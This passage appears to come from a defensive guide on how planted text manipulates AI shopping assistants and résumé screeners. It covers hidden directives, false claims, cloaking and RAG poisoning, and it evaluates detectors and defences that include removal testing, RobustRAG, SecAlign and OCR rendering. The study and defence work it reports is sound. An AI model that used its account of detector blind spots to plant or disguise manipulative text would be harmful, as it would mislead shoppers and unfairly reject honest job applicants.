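Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 résumés have been altered, and that a detector finds 87% of the altered ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 87 altered résumés and 99 honest ones, so its precision, the share of flagged résumés that were actually altered, is only 47%. The cascade detector reaches 86.1% precision because it wrongly flags fewer than 0.2% of honest résumés.

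For the same reason, a vendor's accuracy figure means little without information about the test data. If half of the test documents contain an attack, the same detector has a precision of almost 99%.

### What text-only detectors miss

The general detectors found so few cases mainly because they look for instructions, while most hidden text in résumés consists of claims, such as a list of programming tools. White lettering shows that the list is hidden, but software discards the color when it extracts the text. A detector that receives only the extracted text therefore can't distinguish a résumé that hides the list from one that displays it, even with better training.

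Text-only detectors are also unreliable at finding directives. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on the kind of data that AI agents read, such as calendar entries and product records. At their normal settings, the share of harmless inputs they wrongly flagged ranged from zero to over 90%. One classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

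Liu then adjusted each detector to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2% in another, but it had been trained on examples from the first. A detector from Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent data, catching 82% of the attacks in one and 100% in the other. One of those sets resembles a shopping agent's situation, because Liu placed the directives in product names, which a marketplace seller can write. But the directives told the agent to carry out an unrelated action, not to favour a product, so the results may not apply to text planted to promote one.

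A detector's false-alarm rate carried over from one set of agent data to the other much better than its success at catching attacks did, but its false-alarm rate on ordinary prose did not carry over to agent data. One detector flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30% of the harmless data in one agent set and 67% in the other. An operator therefore needs to test a detector on a sample of their own listings or résumés before relying on it.

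Detectors have particular trouble with harmless text about security. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests them on innocent prompts that mention things like system prompts and instructions, and shows that they block too many. It also warns that the false-alarm rate on such a test doesn't predict the rate in use unless the operator knows how common such language is. Such language is very common in the résumés of security engineers who have worked on prompt injection.

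Checking how the page looks, as well as its text, can reduce this problem. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that searches a PDF or web page for passages resembling entries in a list of known directives. It then makes an image of the small area where each passage should appear and uses optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images, to see which words are visible. The tool treats a passage as hidden only if OCR can't find it, so a paper that openly discusses prompt injection does not set off an alarm.

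PhantomLint raised three alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, all of them false. It also found the hidden directives in all 113 real documents that contained one, including 65 CVs. That result favors the tool, because Murray had found many of these documents by searching for the same sort of phrases that it looks for. The tool took 44 to 68 seconds per document on average. Its phrase search would miss a hidden list of skills. Running the OCR comparison on the whole page would catch such lists, but OCR errors would cause more false alarms.

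Murray also found that programs differ in which hidden text they extract. A common extraction tool ignored text on a PDF layer that was switched off, but ChatGPT could still read it. A check that uses different extraction software from the screening system can therefore miss hidden text that still reaches the model. The safest check compares the displayed page with the exact text that the model receives.

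### Hidden text in web pages

The same comparison works for web pages, but it turns up more innocent differences, because web pages contain a lot of text that their authors never meant to display:

| Place | Ordinary use | Suspicious content |
|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | Telling screen-reader users what a picture shows | Praise or a ranking |
| Metadata and structured data | Giving search engines a summary, price or rating | A rating or award that the visible page doesn't mention |
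| Invisible page elements | Menus and answers that open with a click | A product claim that no click reveals |
| Comments in the code | Notes between developers | Text addressed to an AI system |
| HTTP headers | Technical information that the server sends with the page | Advice about what to recommend |

A photo of the Venlow kettle might have the description "white kettle on a kitchen counter". If the description instead says that experts rank the Venlow first, and the visible page contains nothing similar, someone should investigate.

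Hidden text alone is weak evidence of manipulation. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After filtering, 3.4% still contained hidden text, nearly all of it in HTML comments. Programmers routinely use these comments for notes, so flagging every one would be useless.

The largest count of hidden directives on the open web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, saved in October 2025, for nearly 4,000 known phrases and confirmed directives on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. With more cases from two services that scan internet-connected servers, they had 15,387 directives. About 87% were invisible to visitors:

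| Place | Directives |
|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 |
| Page elements | 4,608 |
| Structured data | 1,996 |
| Comments | 675 |
| Metadata | 221 |

Most directives in page elements were also hidden, usually by matching the text colour to the background, covering the text, or positioning it outside the visible area. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages, about a third of the 4,608 directives had been removed and only 236 were visible.

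Most of the directives tried to make AI systems produce nonsense, to stop them from reusing content, or to expose automated visitors. Few concerned recommendations, with 1,040 promoting content or a product and 48 promoting a job candidate. An operator who finds a hidden directive therefore has to read it before concluding that somebody tried to influence a ranking.

Searching for phrases also produces many false matches. Khodayari and colleagues rejected half of their matches, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google had the same problem in a similar search, so it used its Gemini model and then human reviewers to remove harmless matches. It found businesses using hidden instructions to promote themselves. It also reported a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category seems to cover attempts to steal data or delete files,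 not self-promotion.

Neither search could find hidden claims, such as a made-up award, because these don't contain the phrases used in the searches. In résumés, claims outnumber directives by more than ten to one. If the web is similar, these counts omit most of the hidden text that matters for recommendations.

A check for hidden text has to use the original page, because converting the page to plain text removes the signs that something was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing directives. The models followed 3.9% of the directives when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's code, which shows what is hidden. Some of the difference arose because the code was too long for certain models, which failed to produce a summary.

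A website can also send an AI agent a different page from the one it sends a person, a practice called cloaking. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 10,000 popular sites, once identifying as ChatGPT's page-fetching program and once as an ordinary browser. They found that text written only for agents was rare. The agent got the same page as the browser from 74% of the sites, an altered page from 5% and a refusal from 21%.

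Many pages change between visits because of new headlines or advertisements. A simple comparison would have flagged 7.2% of the sites by chance, so the researchers also fetched each page several times as a browser to measure its normal variation. This kept false alarms below 1%, and the method still found 97% of the differences they created as a test. An operator who has saved the exact text an agent received can run a similar check by opening the page several times in a browser, preferably soon afterwards.

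### Lies in plain sight

All of these checks look for text that a person can't see or for instructions addressed to an AI system, so they miss a false job entry in ordinary black type. Barach (2026) deliberately leaves such entries out of *ResumeShield*, a program that checks résumés, and treats them as a question of truthfulness. In a small test of the program on made-up résumés, the only planted directives it missed were visible. A recruiter who reads the page may still notice a visible directive, but an invented job looks the same as a real one.

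The forum reply about the Venlow passes every check for the same reason. So an operator who checks only for hidden text will miss visible claims, which were the most effective kind of edit in Caville and colleagues' tests.

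## Tracing a skewed answer to ordinary-looking text

The forum reply about the Venlow contains no hidden text or instructions, so an operator has to find it by working back from the recommendation to the pages. Nobody has a correct list of kettles to measure the skew against, but the operator can compare the recommendation with the same model's answer when one of the pages is removed.

### Influence and manipulation

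That comparison measures a text's influence on the answer, which can be legitimate. Suppose a magazine tests the noise of twenty kettles and ranks the Ossel first. Without the magazine's page, the Ossel will probably drop, just as the Venlow drops without the forum reply, but the magazine's test should influence the answer. Résumés show this even more clearly, because deleting a real job from one should lower the applicant's score.

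Whether a text is manipulative depends on who wrote it, why, and whether it is true. The model's output can't settle that, so the operator needs other evidence:

| Evidence about | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A laboratory finds that the "nearly silent" Venlow is louder than most kettles | The writer has poor hearing or a low standard |
| Authorship | The account has only ever praised Venlow products | A new user likes their kettle |
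| Coordination | Three sites publish almost the same praise within a day | All three copied a press release |

Measuring influence first makes sense because a computer can do it, and it usually leaves only a few pages for a person to investigate.

### Removing one page at a time

A removal test is a fixed replay in which the only change is that one page is missing, with many runs of each version. Suppose the Venlow comes first in 14 of 20 runs with all ten pages, but in only 3 of 20 without the forum thread. If the thread made no difference, the 17 first places would fall at random among the 40 runs, and the probability of this exact split would be:

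C(20, 14) · C(20, 3) / C(40, 17) ≈ 0.0005

Adding the more extreme splits, in both directions, gives a p-value of about 0.001. This is Fisher's exact test.

Testing all ten pages takes 220 calls to the model, 20 with each page removed and 20 with nothing removed. Running ten tests also raises the chance of a false positive, so a stricter threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005 is appropriate. The forum thread's result is still significant at that threshold. The test could easily miss a page with a weaker influence, since a fall from 14 first places to 9 has a p-value of 0.20.

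The search shouldn't replace the removed page with another during the test, because that would change two things at once. Removing a whole thread also removes its honest replies, so the operator should then repeat the test with only the suspect reply removed.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) automates this narrowing down with a program called RAGCharacter, which saves the exact prompt behind each answer. When someone reports a wrong answer, the program masks up to five passages one at a time and reruns the model after each. It does the same with up to five sentences from the most influential passage and then up to twelve phrases, and shortens the best phrase in up to six steps. This process takes at most 28 reruns, apart from a few checks, and the program can go through it three times if several passages support the answer.

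Cui and Liu tested the method on factual questions with five attacks. They used four open-weights models and compared the text the method picked out with the planted text. The average character overlap ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the attack and the document collection. Earlier methods, which they adapted to pick out phrases, scored between 0.19 and 0.81.

RAGCharacter also has a shortcut that would mislead an auditor working for a kettle seller. Before its longer search, it masks the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it, and stops if the output changes. Masking the word "Venlow" could remove that kettle from the list even if the passage were an honest review, so for recommendations it is better to mask the praise and leave the name.

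### When several pages agree

Removing one page at a time can fail when several pages promote the same product. Here is an invented case with three planted pages among the ten:

| Pages removed | Runs with the Venlow first, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Forum thread | 13 |
| Blog ranking | 14 |
| Question-and-answer page | 12 |
| All three of these | 3 |
| Three other pages | 15 |

Each planted page looks harmless when it is the only one removed, because the other two are enough to keep the Venlow on top. The control in the last row shows that the drop to 3 didn't happen just because the model had fewer pages to read.

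Ten pages contain 120 different sets of three, and testing them all would take 2,400 calls. Grouping the pages by owner, account, posting date or shared wording reduces the number of tests. With four groups, removing one group at a time takes 100 calls, including the baseline. The signs that Tang and colleagues used to map the Chinese paid-article trade, such as shared headlines and posts within a day of each other, could be used to group the pages. These signs are also evidence of coordination, so a group that shows them and changes the ranking when removed deserves a closer look.

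Often the operator can't tell which pages belong together. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on tracing malicious code suggestions to their sources, describes a method that runs the model on random subsets of the sources and fits a simple statistical model to estimate each source's effect. Suppose any one of the three planted pages is enough to put the Venlow first in 70% of runs, and that it comes first in 10% without any of them. Removing only the forum thread leaves the rate at 70%. But if each page has a 50% chance of being included in each run, the Venlow comes first in 70% of the runs with the thread and 55% of those without it, because a quarter of the runs without the thread also lack the other two planted pages. About 320 runs would usually be enough to detect that difference, and the same runs provide estimates for all ten pages.

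### Detectors that examine the retrieved set

Removal testing takes 220 calls per answer, which is too many to run on every query. A detector that needs less computation can look for documents that seem unusual, either on their own or compared with the others.

Unusual wording is a poor clue that a text was planted. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter on directives and on false texts made with the PoisonedRAG method. When they set the threshold above the perplexity of 1,000 ordinary texts, the filter missed every planted text in one of three document collections and between 28% and 100% in the other two. A lower threshold caught more planted texts in those two collections but wrongly flagged up to 80% of the legitimate texts.

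The researchers also had a language model sort the retrieved texts into two clusters, then checked which cluster led to the wrong answer. This method found at least 98% of the directives but missed 30% to 63% of the PoisonedRAG texts. In shopping, searching for near-duplicates can also flag honest product pages, because retailers routinely copy the manufacturer's description. Someone planting text can avoid such a search by having a language model word each post differently.

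*BiRD*, from May 2026, uses the way documents rank one another. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BiRD*, noticed that texts planted for the same question tend to resemble both the question and each other. Their program retrieves 20 documents for a query, then uses each document as a query of its own. It compares the two rankings by Spearman's correlation ρ, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when the order is reversed:

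score = similarity to the query / (1 − ρ)

The program discards documents that score above 2.5. A document with a similarity of 0.8, for instance, goes if ρ is above 0.68. Gao and colleagues planted five documents per question and tested two attacks on three question collections, with three retrievers and three small open-weights models. These are averages over the 27 combinations:

| | Without BiRD | With BiRD |
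|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG attacks that succeeded | 87% | 23% |
| Prompt injections that succeeded | 28% | 29% |
| Correct answers when nothing was planted | 79% | 68% |

BiRD works well against PoisonedRAG and adds about 0.9 seconds per query. In one combination, it cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 6%, a larger reduction than the 54% maximum reported in the abstract. But it did nothing against prompt injection, and it discarded enough legitimate text to lower accuracy by 11 points. Gao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about BiRD and makes the planted texts less alike. A single planted reply in a genuine forum thread is also unlikely to show the pattern BiRD detects, since most of the thread is legitimate text.

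Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for influential words that recur across documents. Their detector, TRACE, measures how strongly each word affects the model's probability of beginning its answer with a fixed phrase y, "Yes, the answer is:":

influence of word i = ‖ ∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x) ‖

Here x is the document as a list of vectors, and the gradient ∇ measures how much a small change in word i's vector would change the log-probability. TRACE collects influential words that recur in at least four of five retrieved documents, then runs a second check on them. In PoisonedRAG attacks, it caught 88% of the poisoned document sets and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones.

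The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the same answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish honest agreement from malicious agreement, and that a single planted document is outside its scope. They also warn that if attacks were rare, with 1% of retrieved sets poisoned, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Honest reviewers often agree about a good product, so the false-alarm rate for recommendations could well be closer to 39% than 13%.

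### From a wrong answer back to its sources

Other methods start with an answer that a user has reported as wrong. RAGForensics, by Zhang and colleagues, has a language model read each retrieved text and judge whether it tries to induce the reported answer, "regardless of whether it is correct". It replaces the texts that the model flags and repeats the process until it has a full set that passes. If rerunning the question still produces the wrong answer, the removed texts weren't its only cause, and the model that gave the answer may have learned something false in training.

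The wording of that prompt shows that RAGForensics checks whether a text influenced the answer. It can treat influence as proof of poisoning only because someone has already established that the answer is wrong. If an operator reported the Venlow's first-place ranking as an error, RAGForensics would also label an honest review praising the Venlow as poisoned.

A successor, RAGOrigin, comes from several of the same researchers. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, rerun the question on successive groups of documents, in order of similarity to the question, until half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. They then give each document in those groups a score:

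responsibility = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃) / 3

z₁ is the document's similarity to the question, z₂ is how well a language model can predict the question from the document, and z₃ is how likely the document makes the wrong answer. Each is in standard deviations from the average. A clustering program splits the documents into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher group as poisoned. Some group will always be the higher one, even if every document is honest, so this step also depends on knowing that someone planted something.

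RAGOrigin did much better than RAGForensics against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. In two of the collections, RAGOrigin missed none of the texts planted for that purpose, while RAGForensics missed 54% to 87%, apparently because instructions in the texts misled the model judging them. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per case on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees.

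A third approach reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. For *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded activations while models gave correct answers and while planted text made them give false ones. They trained a small neural network to separate the two kinds, and it classifies a new answer by its most similar labelled example. It detected at least 97% of poisoned answers even when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted.

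| Method | What it flags | What it needs | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Documents | A reported wrong answer | 97–100% | Up to 2.7% |
| RAGOrigin | Documents | A reported wrong answer | 99–100% | Up to 3% |
| RevPRAG | The answer only | The model's activations | 97–99.9% | 0.1–7% |

The RAGForensics row covers two versions of PoisonedRAG and a directive attack, and the RAGOrigin row covers nine attacks. The RevPRAG row covers PoisonedRAG with five models, the largest being Llama 2 13B, but RevPRAG did about as well against two other attacks.

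An operator of a shopping assistant should expect lower rates than these, because the tests mostly used factual questions for which the researchers knew the right answer and had planted a wrong one. A shopper who is recommended the Venlow has no reason to report an error. RevPRAG doesn't need a report, but its network was trained on examples of correct and false answers, and it is unclear how it would classify a list of kettles in which no entry is plainly false. It also needs the model's activations, which most operators who rent a model can't read.

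The simplest method is to ask the model which sources it used. When Zhang and colleagues tried this for comparison with RAGForensics, the method found nearly all the directives but missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts.

### Signs in the answer

An answer can also contain clues, though none is strong evidence alone. One is praise that the retrieved pages don't support, but models also make up praise for real brands. This clue is missing when the planted text supplies the praise. For example, if an answer calls the Venlow nearly silent, the forum reply supports that claim.

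Another clue is an unfamiliar brand. The operator can ask the model the same question without any pages. If the brand appears only when the model has the pages, it probably came from them, but the same is true of any legitimate new product. Luo and Chen tried two filters that required wider agreement on a brand, which suppressed 52% to 79% of legitimate recommendations. A well-known company that plants text would also pass such a check easily.

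A sudden change between two dates is more useful if the operator saved the pages on both days. The operator can then run today's model several times on each set of pages:

| Result with today's model | Likely cause of the change |
|---|---|
| The Venlow leads only with the new pages | Something in the pages |
| The Venlow leads with both sets | An update to the model or its instructions |
| The Venlow leads with neither | Chance, or a difference between the replay and the live system |

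A page that skews the answer may still be an honest new review. Removal testing can identify the page, but someone then has to investigate who wrote it.

### A routine audit

A regular audit can find changes that no user would report. The operator chooses a fixed list of questions and never changes their wording. Most are common questions for which the search often returns pages that outsiders can edit. For each question, the operator also saves a baseline, which is a set of retrieved pages that a person has checked.

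Each week, the operator runs every question several times each on the live system and on its baseline pages. If the baseline results change, the model or its settings have probably changed. If only the live results change, the new pages are worth testing. With 30 questions and ten runs per question on each setup, this takes 600 calls. Removal tests on three suspicious answers add 660.

Tracking five brands for each question means 150 comparisons a week, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could set off about seven false alarms. An operator who treats each alarm as proof of manipulation will soon accuse an honest seller. It is safer to use alarms only to decide which answers to test further, and to repeat the removal test with new runs before contacting anyone.

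The operator should also measure how many false claims the audit misses. One way is to add false claims to unpublished copies of the baseline pages and have someone who doesn't know which copies were altered run the audit. If the audit finds 12 of 20 added claims, the detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. The added claims should resemble what sellers write, because clumsy ones are easier to catch and would inflate the detection rate.

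A baseline can itself contain planted text. If the Venlow reply was already in the forum thread when the operator saved the pages, the Venlow's first place will look normal in every later audit. Whoever checks the baseline therefore needs to look into who wrote the most influential pages, and do so again whenever new products require replacing the saved set.

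## Changing the system so that planted text counts for less

An audit finds planted text only after it has affected an answer. An operator can also change the system in advance so that planted text has less effect, for example by warning the model, filtering its answers or controlling what it reads. These changes also affect honest sellers and applicants, so the operator has to weigh the manipulation prevented against the good recommendations lost and the people wrongly rejected.

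### Four defences for a shopping assistant

Luo and Chen tested four defences on their Chinese shopping questions, with an invented brand on the top three of the ten pages:

| Defence | Models | Effect on the invented brand | Legitimate recommendations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model about unfamiliar brands | All 12 | Fooled rate rose from 42.7% to about 53% | Not measured |
| Accept only brands the model already knew | 6 open-weights | Removed 95% of its recommendations | 62–79% |
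| Accept only brands named on at least four pages | All 12 | Removed 90% of its recommendations | 52–73% |
| Put editorial pages first | 6 open-weights | Fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1% | None removed directly |

The warning told the model to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands without enough support from independent sources, and to rank them lower or leave them out. It raised the fooled rate by 10.5 percentage points overall and by 24 points in the six closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The rate rose from 40% to 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 48% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.7. It fell by an average of 3 points in the open-weights models.

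Luo and Chen think the warning makes a model consider a name it would otherwise have passed over in favour of familiar brands. The results by category fit this explanation. The rate rose by 32 points for phones and computers, where models normally rely on familiar brands, but by only 6 points for restaurants, where they were already easy to fool.

The wording of the warning may also have helped the invented brand. The warning told the model to look for support from several sources, and the invented brand appeared on three pages, while about half of the real brands the models recommended appeared on fewer. A model that followed the warning carefully could therefore have found the invented brand better supported than many real ones. Luo and Chen did not test a warning without the instruction about sources, so both explanations remain possible.

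### Filters that favour famous brands

The second defence is a filter that accepts a brand from the final answer only if it is one of five that the model named without seeing any pages. Invented brands are almost never among those five, but most of the real brands that a search finds are not either, so the filter removed 68% of legitimate recommendations on average. Even a brand that the model knows well may not be among its first five.

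The third defence counts pages, and its results depend on the number required:

| Pages required, out of ten | Invented brand caught | Legitimate recommendations removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

The filter starts to work when it requires four pages because Luo and Chen planted the brand on exactly three. A brand planted on four pages would pass, and requiring five would remove even more real brands. The measured loss of real brands may be slightly too high, because swapping the names also removed some mentions of real brands from the pages.

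Luo and Chen did not measure the harm to new or small businesses separately, but an invented example shows why both filters would hit them hardest:

| Kettle | On the model's own list | Pages naming it | Planted text | Result with either filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ossel, from a famous maker | Yes | 6 | No | Accepted |
| Hartsby, from a famous maker | Yes | 5 | Yes | Accepted |
| Tarnwick, from a new maker | No | 2 | No | Removed |
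| Venlow, from a new maker | No | 3 | Yes | Removed |

The filters favor the better-known kettles, regardless of whether their makers are honest. The Tarnwick's maker can do nothing about the first filter until a later model's training data covers the company. To pass the second, it needs more pages, which gives an honest company a reason to buy the mass-posted articles the filter was supposed to counter.

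### Putting editorial pages first

The fourth defence changes only the order of the ten pages. Editorial pages go first, then commercial pages, then user-generated ones, and pages of the same kind keep their search order. Luo and Chen classified 63 websites by hand and treated all others as commercial.

The new order lowered the fooled rate in all six models, though the change was statistically significant only in the three most vulnerable. Models stopped recommending the invented brand in 219 of 1,350 cases but started recommending it in another 106. The net improvement was 113 cases, or about a sixth of the 680 in which they had originally recommended it.

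The 106 new failures make sense because the test altered the top three search results whatever their kind, and only about a third of those were known user-generated pages. The new order could move an altered editorial page from third place to first, where it has more influence. The defence would move down every page from a seller who can post only on forums, so it might work better against that seller than it did in the test.

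The defence would work less well against a company that praises itself on its own website, because Luo and Chen's editorial category includes official brand sites. A company's list of the best products that puts its own first could then move above an independent forum discussion. The categories reflect who can publish on a site, but an operator also needs to know who benefits from the page. Small restaurants that people discuss only on forums would probably drop in the ranking too, even though the defence deletes none of their pages.

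### A warning and extra training for a résumé screen

Mu and colleagues tried a similar warning in their résumé tests, and it helped there. They told the model to classify any candidate who was trying to cheat as "no match". They also trained a model to notice instructions that don't belong in the text it is reading, using a method they call FIDS.

The researchers built the training data from 10,000 ordinary requests with accompanying text, inserting an unrelated instruction from another request at a random point in each text. In one example, a passage about aircraft parts contained a request to list smartphone features. The model learned to point out the stray request instead of carrying it out. None of the examples were résumés, so an employer wouldn't need a collection of manipulated résumés to use the method.

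The reductions in attack success that Mu and colleagues report, 10.1%, 15.4% and 26.3%, are percentage points. So are the increases in what they call false rejections. The table averages their results over the four kinds of planted text. The last two columns apply those results to 10,000 applicants, 1% of whom have altered their résumés:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest candidates accepted | Successful attacks prevented | Honest candidates newly rejected |
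|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% | – | – |
| Warning | 32.1% | 33.7% | 10 | 1,240 |
| Training | 26.8% | 35.9% | 15 | 1,030 |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% | 26 | 1,920 |

Using both defences prevents 62% of the successful attacks, but it also rejects 42% of the honest candidates whom the screen would have accepted without them. Because so few résumés are altered, more than 70 honest candidates are rejected for each attack prevented. The ratio would probably be worse in practice, because most hidden text in real résumés is a list of skills, which succeeded in only 16.3% of cases without a defence and 6.6% with both.

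"False rejection" may be too strong a term, since Mu and colleagues compare the defended model's decisions with its own earlier ones, not with correct answers. Some of the newly rejected candidates may have been unsuitable. An employer who always interviews the same number of people would also lose less than the table suggests if the defence lowered everyone's rating about equally, which Mu and colleagues did not test. Part of the fall in successful attacks may also come from the model becoming stricter rather than better at spotting manipulation.

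The averages hide large differences between the kinds of text:

| Planted text | No defence | Warning | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Keyword list | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Relaxed requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |

The warning did almost nothing against text that relaxed the job requirements, perhaps because the model treated that text as part of the job description rather than as cheating by the candidate. The acceptance rate without a defence, 46.2%, matches the rate Mu and colleagues report for Qwen3 8B without reasoning, so these results probably come from that small model.

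The warning had different effects on other models. With GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, it cut the success rate of directives from 82.6% to 8.4%, but the success rate of invented experience fell only from 99.6% to 85.9%. Employers therefore need to test a warning on the model they use. The test should include honest résumés, because the model in these experiments outputs only a category, so a recruiter can't see which résumés it treated as dishonest.

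### Separating instructions from data

FIDS is one of a group of methods that train models to treat instructions and data differently. The best known are StruQ and SecAlign, both from 2025. StruQ puts the operator's request and the outside text in separate sections, divided by special markers. A program removes those markers from the outside text so that nobody can use them to disguise planted text as the operator's request. The developers then train the model on examples in which the data section contains instructions but the correct response follows only the operator's request.

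SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses. If a page about kettles contained a hidden request to list the Venlow first, the good response would answer the shopper's question and the bad one would follow the hidden request. Training makes the good response more likely and the bad one less likely.

Neither method leads the model to discount the forum reply that calls the Venlow nearly silent, because the reply is in the data section, where it belongs, and contains no instruction. The same limit applies to hiring, since most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés consists of claims rather than instructions.

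The FIDS results partly agree. Training lowered the success of keyword lists by only 4 points, compared with 15 for directives. But it also lowered the success of invented experience by 17 points, even though a false job entry is a claim rather than a directive. The false entries in these tests were labelled as hidden, so the trained model may have detected that they looked out of place. An invented job in ordinary type would not stand out in this way.

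When a laboratory reports how well a new model resists prompt injection, operators should therefore check what the test counted. If it counted only whether the model obeyed planted instructions, a good score is no evidence that the model can handle false claims.

### Answering from each page separately

In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the pages together, so one planted page can affect how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, RobustRAG, that prevents this by having the model answer the question from each page separately. A program then combines the answers.

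The simplest way to combine them is a vote. Suppose that k′ of the retrieved pages are planted, and that among the honest pages the leading answer has v₁ votes and the second has v₂. The leading answer is certain to win if:

v₁ − v₂ > k′

Each planted page can add only one vote to a competing answer, so k′ pages can't overcome a lead of more than k′ votes. This holds whatever the pages contain, even if their author knows exactly how the system works. Only test results support the defences described above, and a new kind of planted text may get past them.

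For example, suppose one of ten pages is planted and the other nine give the Ossel four votes, the Pellam two, the Hartsby two and the Quorley one. The Ossel leads by two, so the planted page can't change the winner.

Voting works badly for free-text answers, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG can instead collect the keywords from each answer, count how many answers contain each one, and discard the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages again. With ten usable answers and the settings for short questions, a keyword has to appear in two answers, so an attacker needs two planted pages to introduce a new name. A second version combines the model's probabilities for each next word.

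Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG mainly with one planted page out of ten. For 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short free-text questions, they could prove that the answer would be right whatever that page contained. At most 15% of actual attacks on the short questions succeeded, compared with up to 97% without the defence. When nothing was planted, RobustRAG made little difference to accuracy on most short questions. Quality scores for written biographies fell more, from 78.4 to 64.8 for one model under the keyword method. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

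The guarantee requires useful honest pages to outnumber planted ones, and it disappeared when Xiang and colleagues planted five of the ten pages. For recommendations, even a clear majority of honest pages may not be enough, because honest pages often recommend different things, as Luo and Chen's restaurant pages did. If seven honest pages each recommend a different restaurant and three planted pages recommend the same invented one, the invented one wins with three votes, against one for each of the others. A vote could make the problem worse in the categories where models are already easiest to fool.

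Counting one vote per owner instead of one per page would help when one seller controls several pages, provided the operator can tell who owns them. The model also can't compare noise readings from two tests unless it sees them together. RobustRAG can reduce that problem by grouping several pages, but then one planted page affects the whole group's answer.

Voting doesn't help within a single résumé, because one person wrote all of it. But a screening system can rate each applicant in a separate call to the model. An instruction planted in Brandt's résumé then can't lower Teller's rating, although it can still raise Brandt's and keep Teller from getting the interview.

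### Successors from 2026

Newer methods look for planted pages before the model answers. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use a second model to turn the question, and then the question with each page, into lists of numbers. The difference between the two lists represents the page's effect:

δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

Here h₀ comes from the question alone and hᵢ from the question with page i. The program limits unusually large differences and subtracts the average to remove what all the pages have in common. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the results. One extreme page has little influence on that point. In one dimension, for example, the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 3, while the average is 22. The program scores each page based on its direction from that point and from its nearest neighbours, then keeps at most half of the pages.

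Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every planted page if fewer than half of the pages are planted, the honest pages have similar effects, and each planted page differs enough from every honest one. They don't claim that every false page meets the last condition. It plausibly holds for a factual question, where honest pages support the same answer and planted ones contradict it. But honest kettle reviews often disagree, so a false one can look like just another opinion.

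*PRA-RAG* (2026) takes several samples of three texts from the eight the system retrieves and combines their numerical representations. In its standard test, one of the eight texts is planted (20%, rounded down), which is a much easier test than three agreeing planted pages out of ten.

A defence can also act earlier, at the search stage. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of defences, describes training the search component on misleading documents so that it ranks them lower. For a shopping assistant, this runs into the same problem as the other methods, because a false review of a kettle is just as relevant to the question as an honest one.

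### Reading only what a person can see

Hidden text is easier to handle, because the system can avoid reading it. Software can convert each page to an image, then either have the model read the image or use OCR to turn it back into text. White text on a white background doesn't show up in the image, whether it contains a claim or an instruction.

An employer who does this doesn't need to decide whether the applicant meant to cheat. If the software drops a decorative watermark or a leftover from a template, an honest applicant loses nothing. This avoids the main problem with detectors, which is that a false alarm can keep someone from getting an interview. OCR errors can still harm an applicant, for instance by turning "2016" into "2018", and the software may still read very pale text. Web pages need more care, because honest information may appear only after a click.

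Mu and colleagues recommend a version that needs fewer resources, which removes invisible text and formatting code and passes on plain text. The software has to remove the invisible text before converting the file, because plain text doesn't show which words were hidden. They also advise keeping the original file with the cleaned text so that somebody can later check what the software removed.

### Fixed fields and outside records

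A ranking model doesn't have to read free text. One model can fill in a form for each kettle with its price, capacity and measured noise level, and a second model or a simple formula can rank the kettles from the forms. The form has no field for general praise or a request to list the Venlow first. The first model still reads the planted text, so the form should accept only numbers or fixed choices where possible, and each entry should include the passage it came from.

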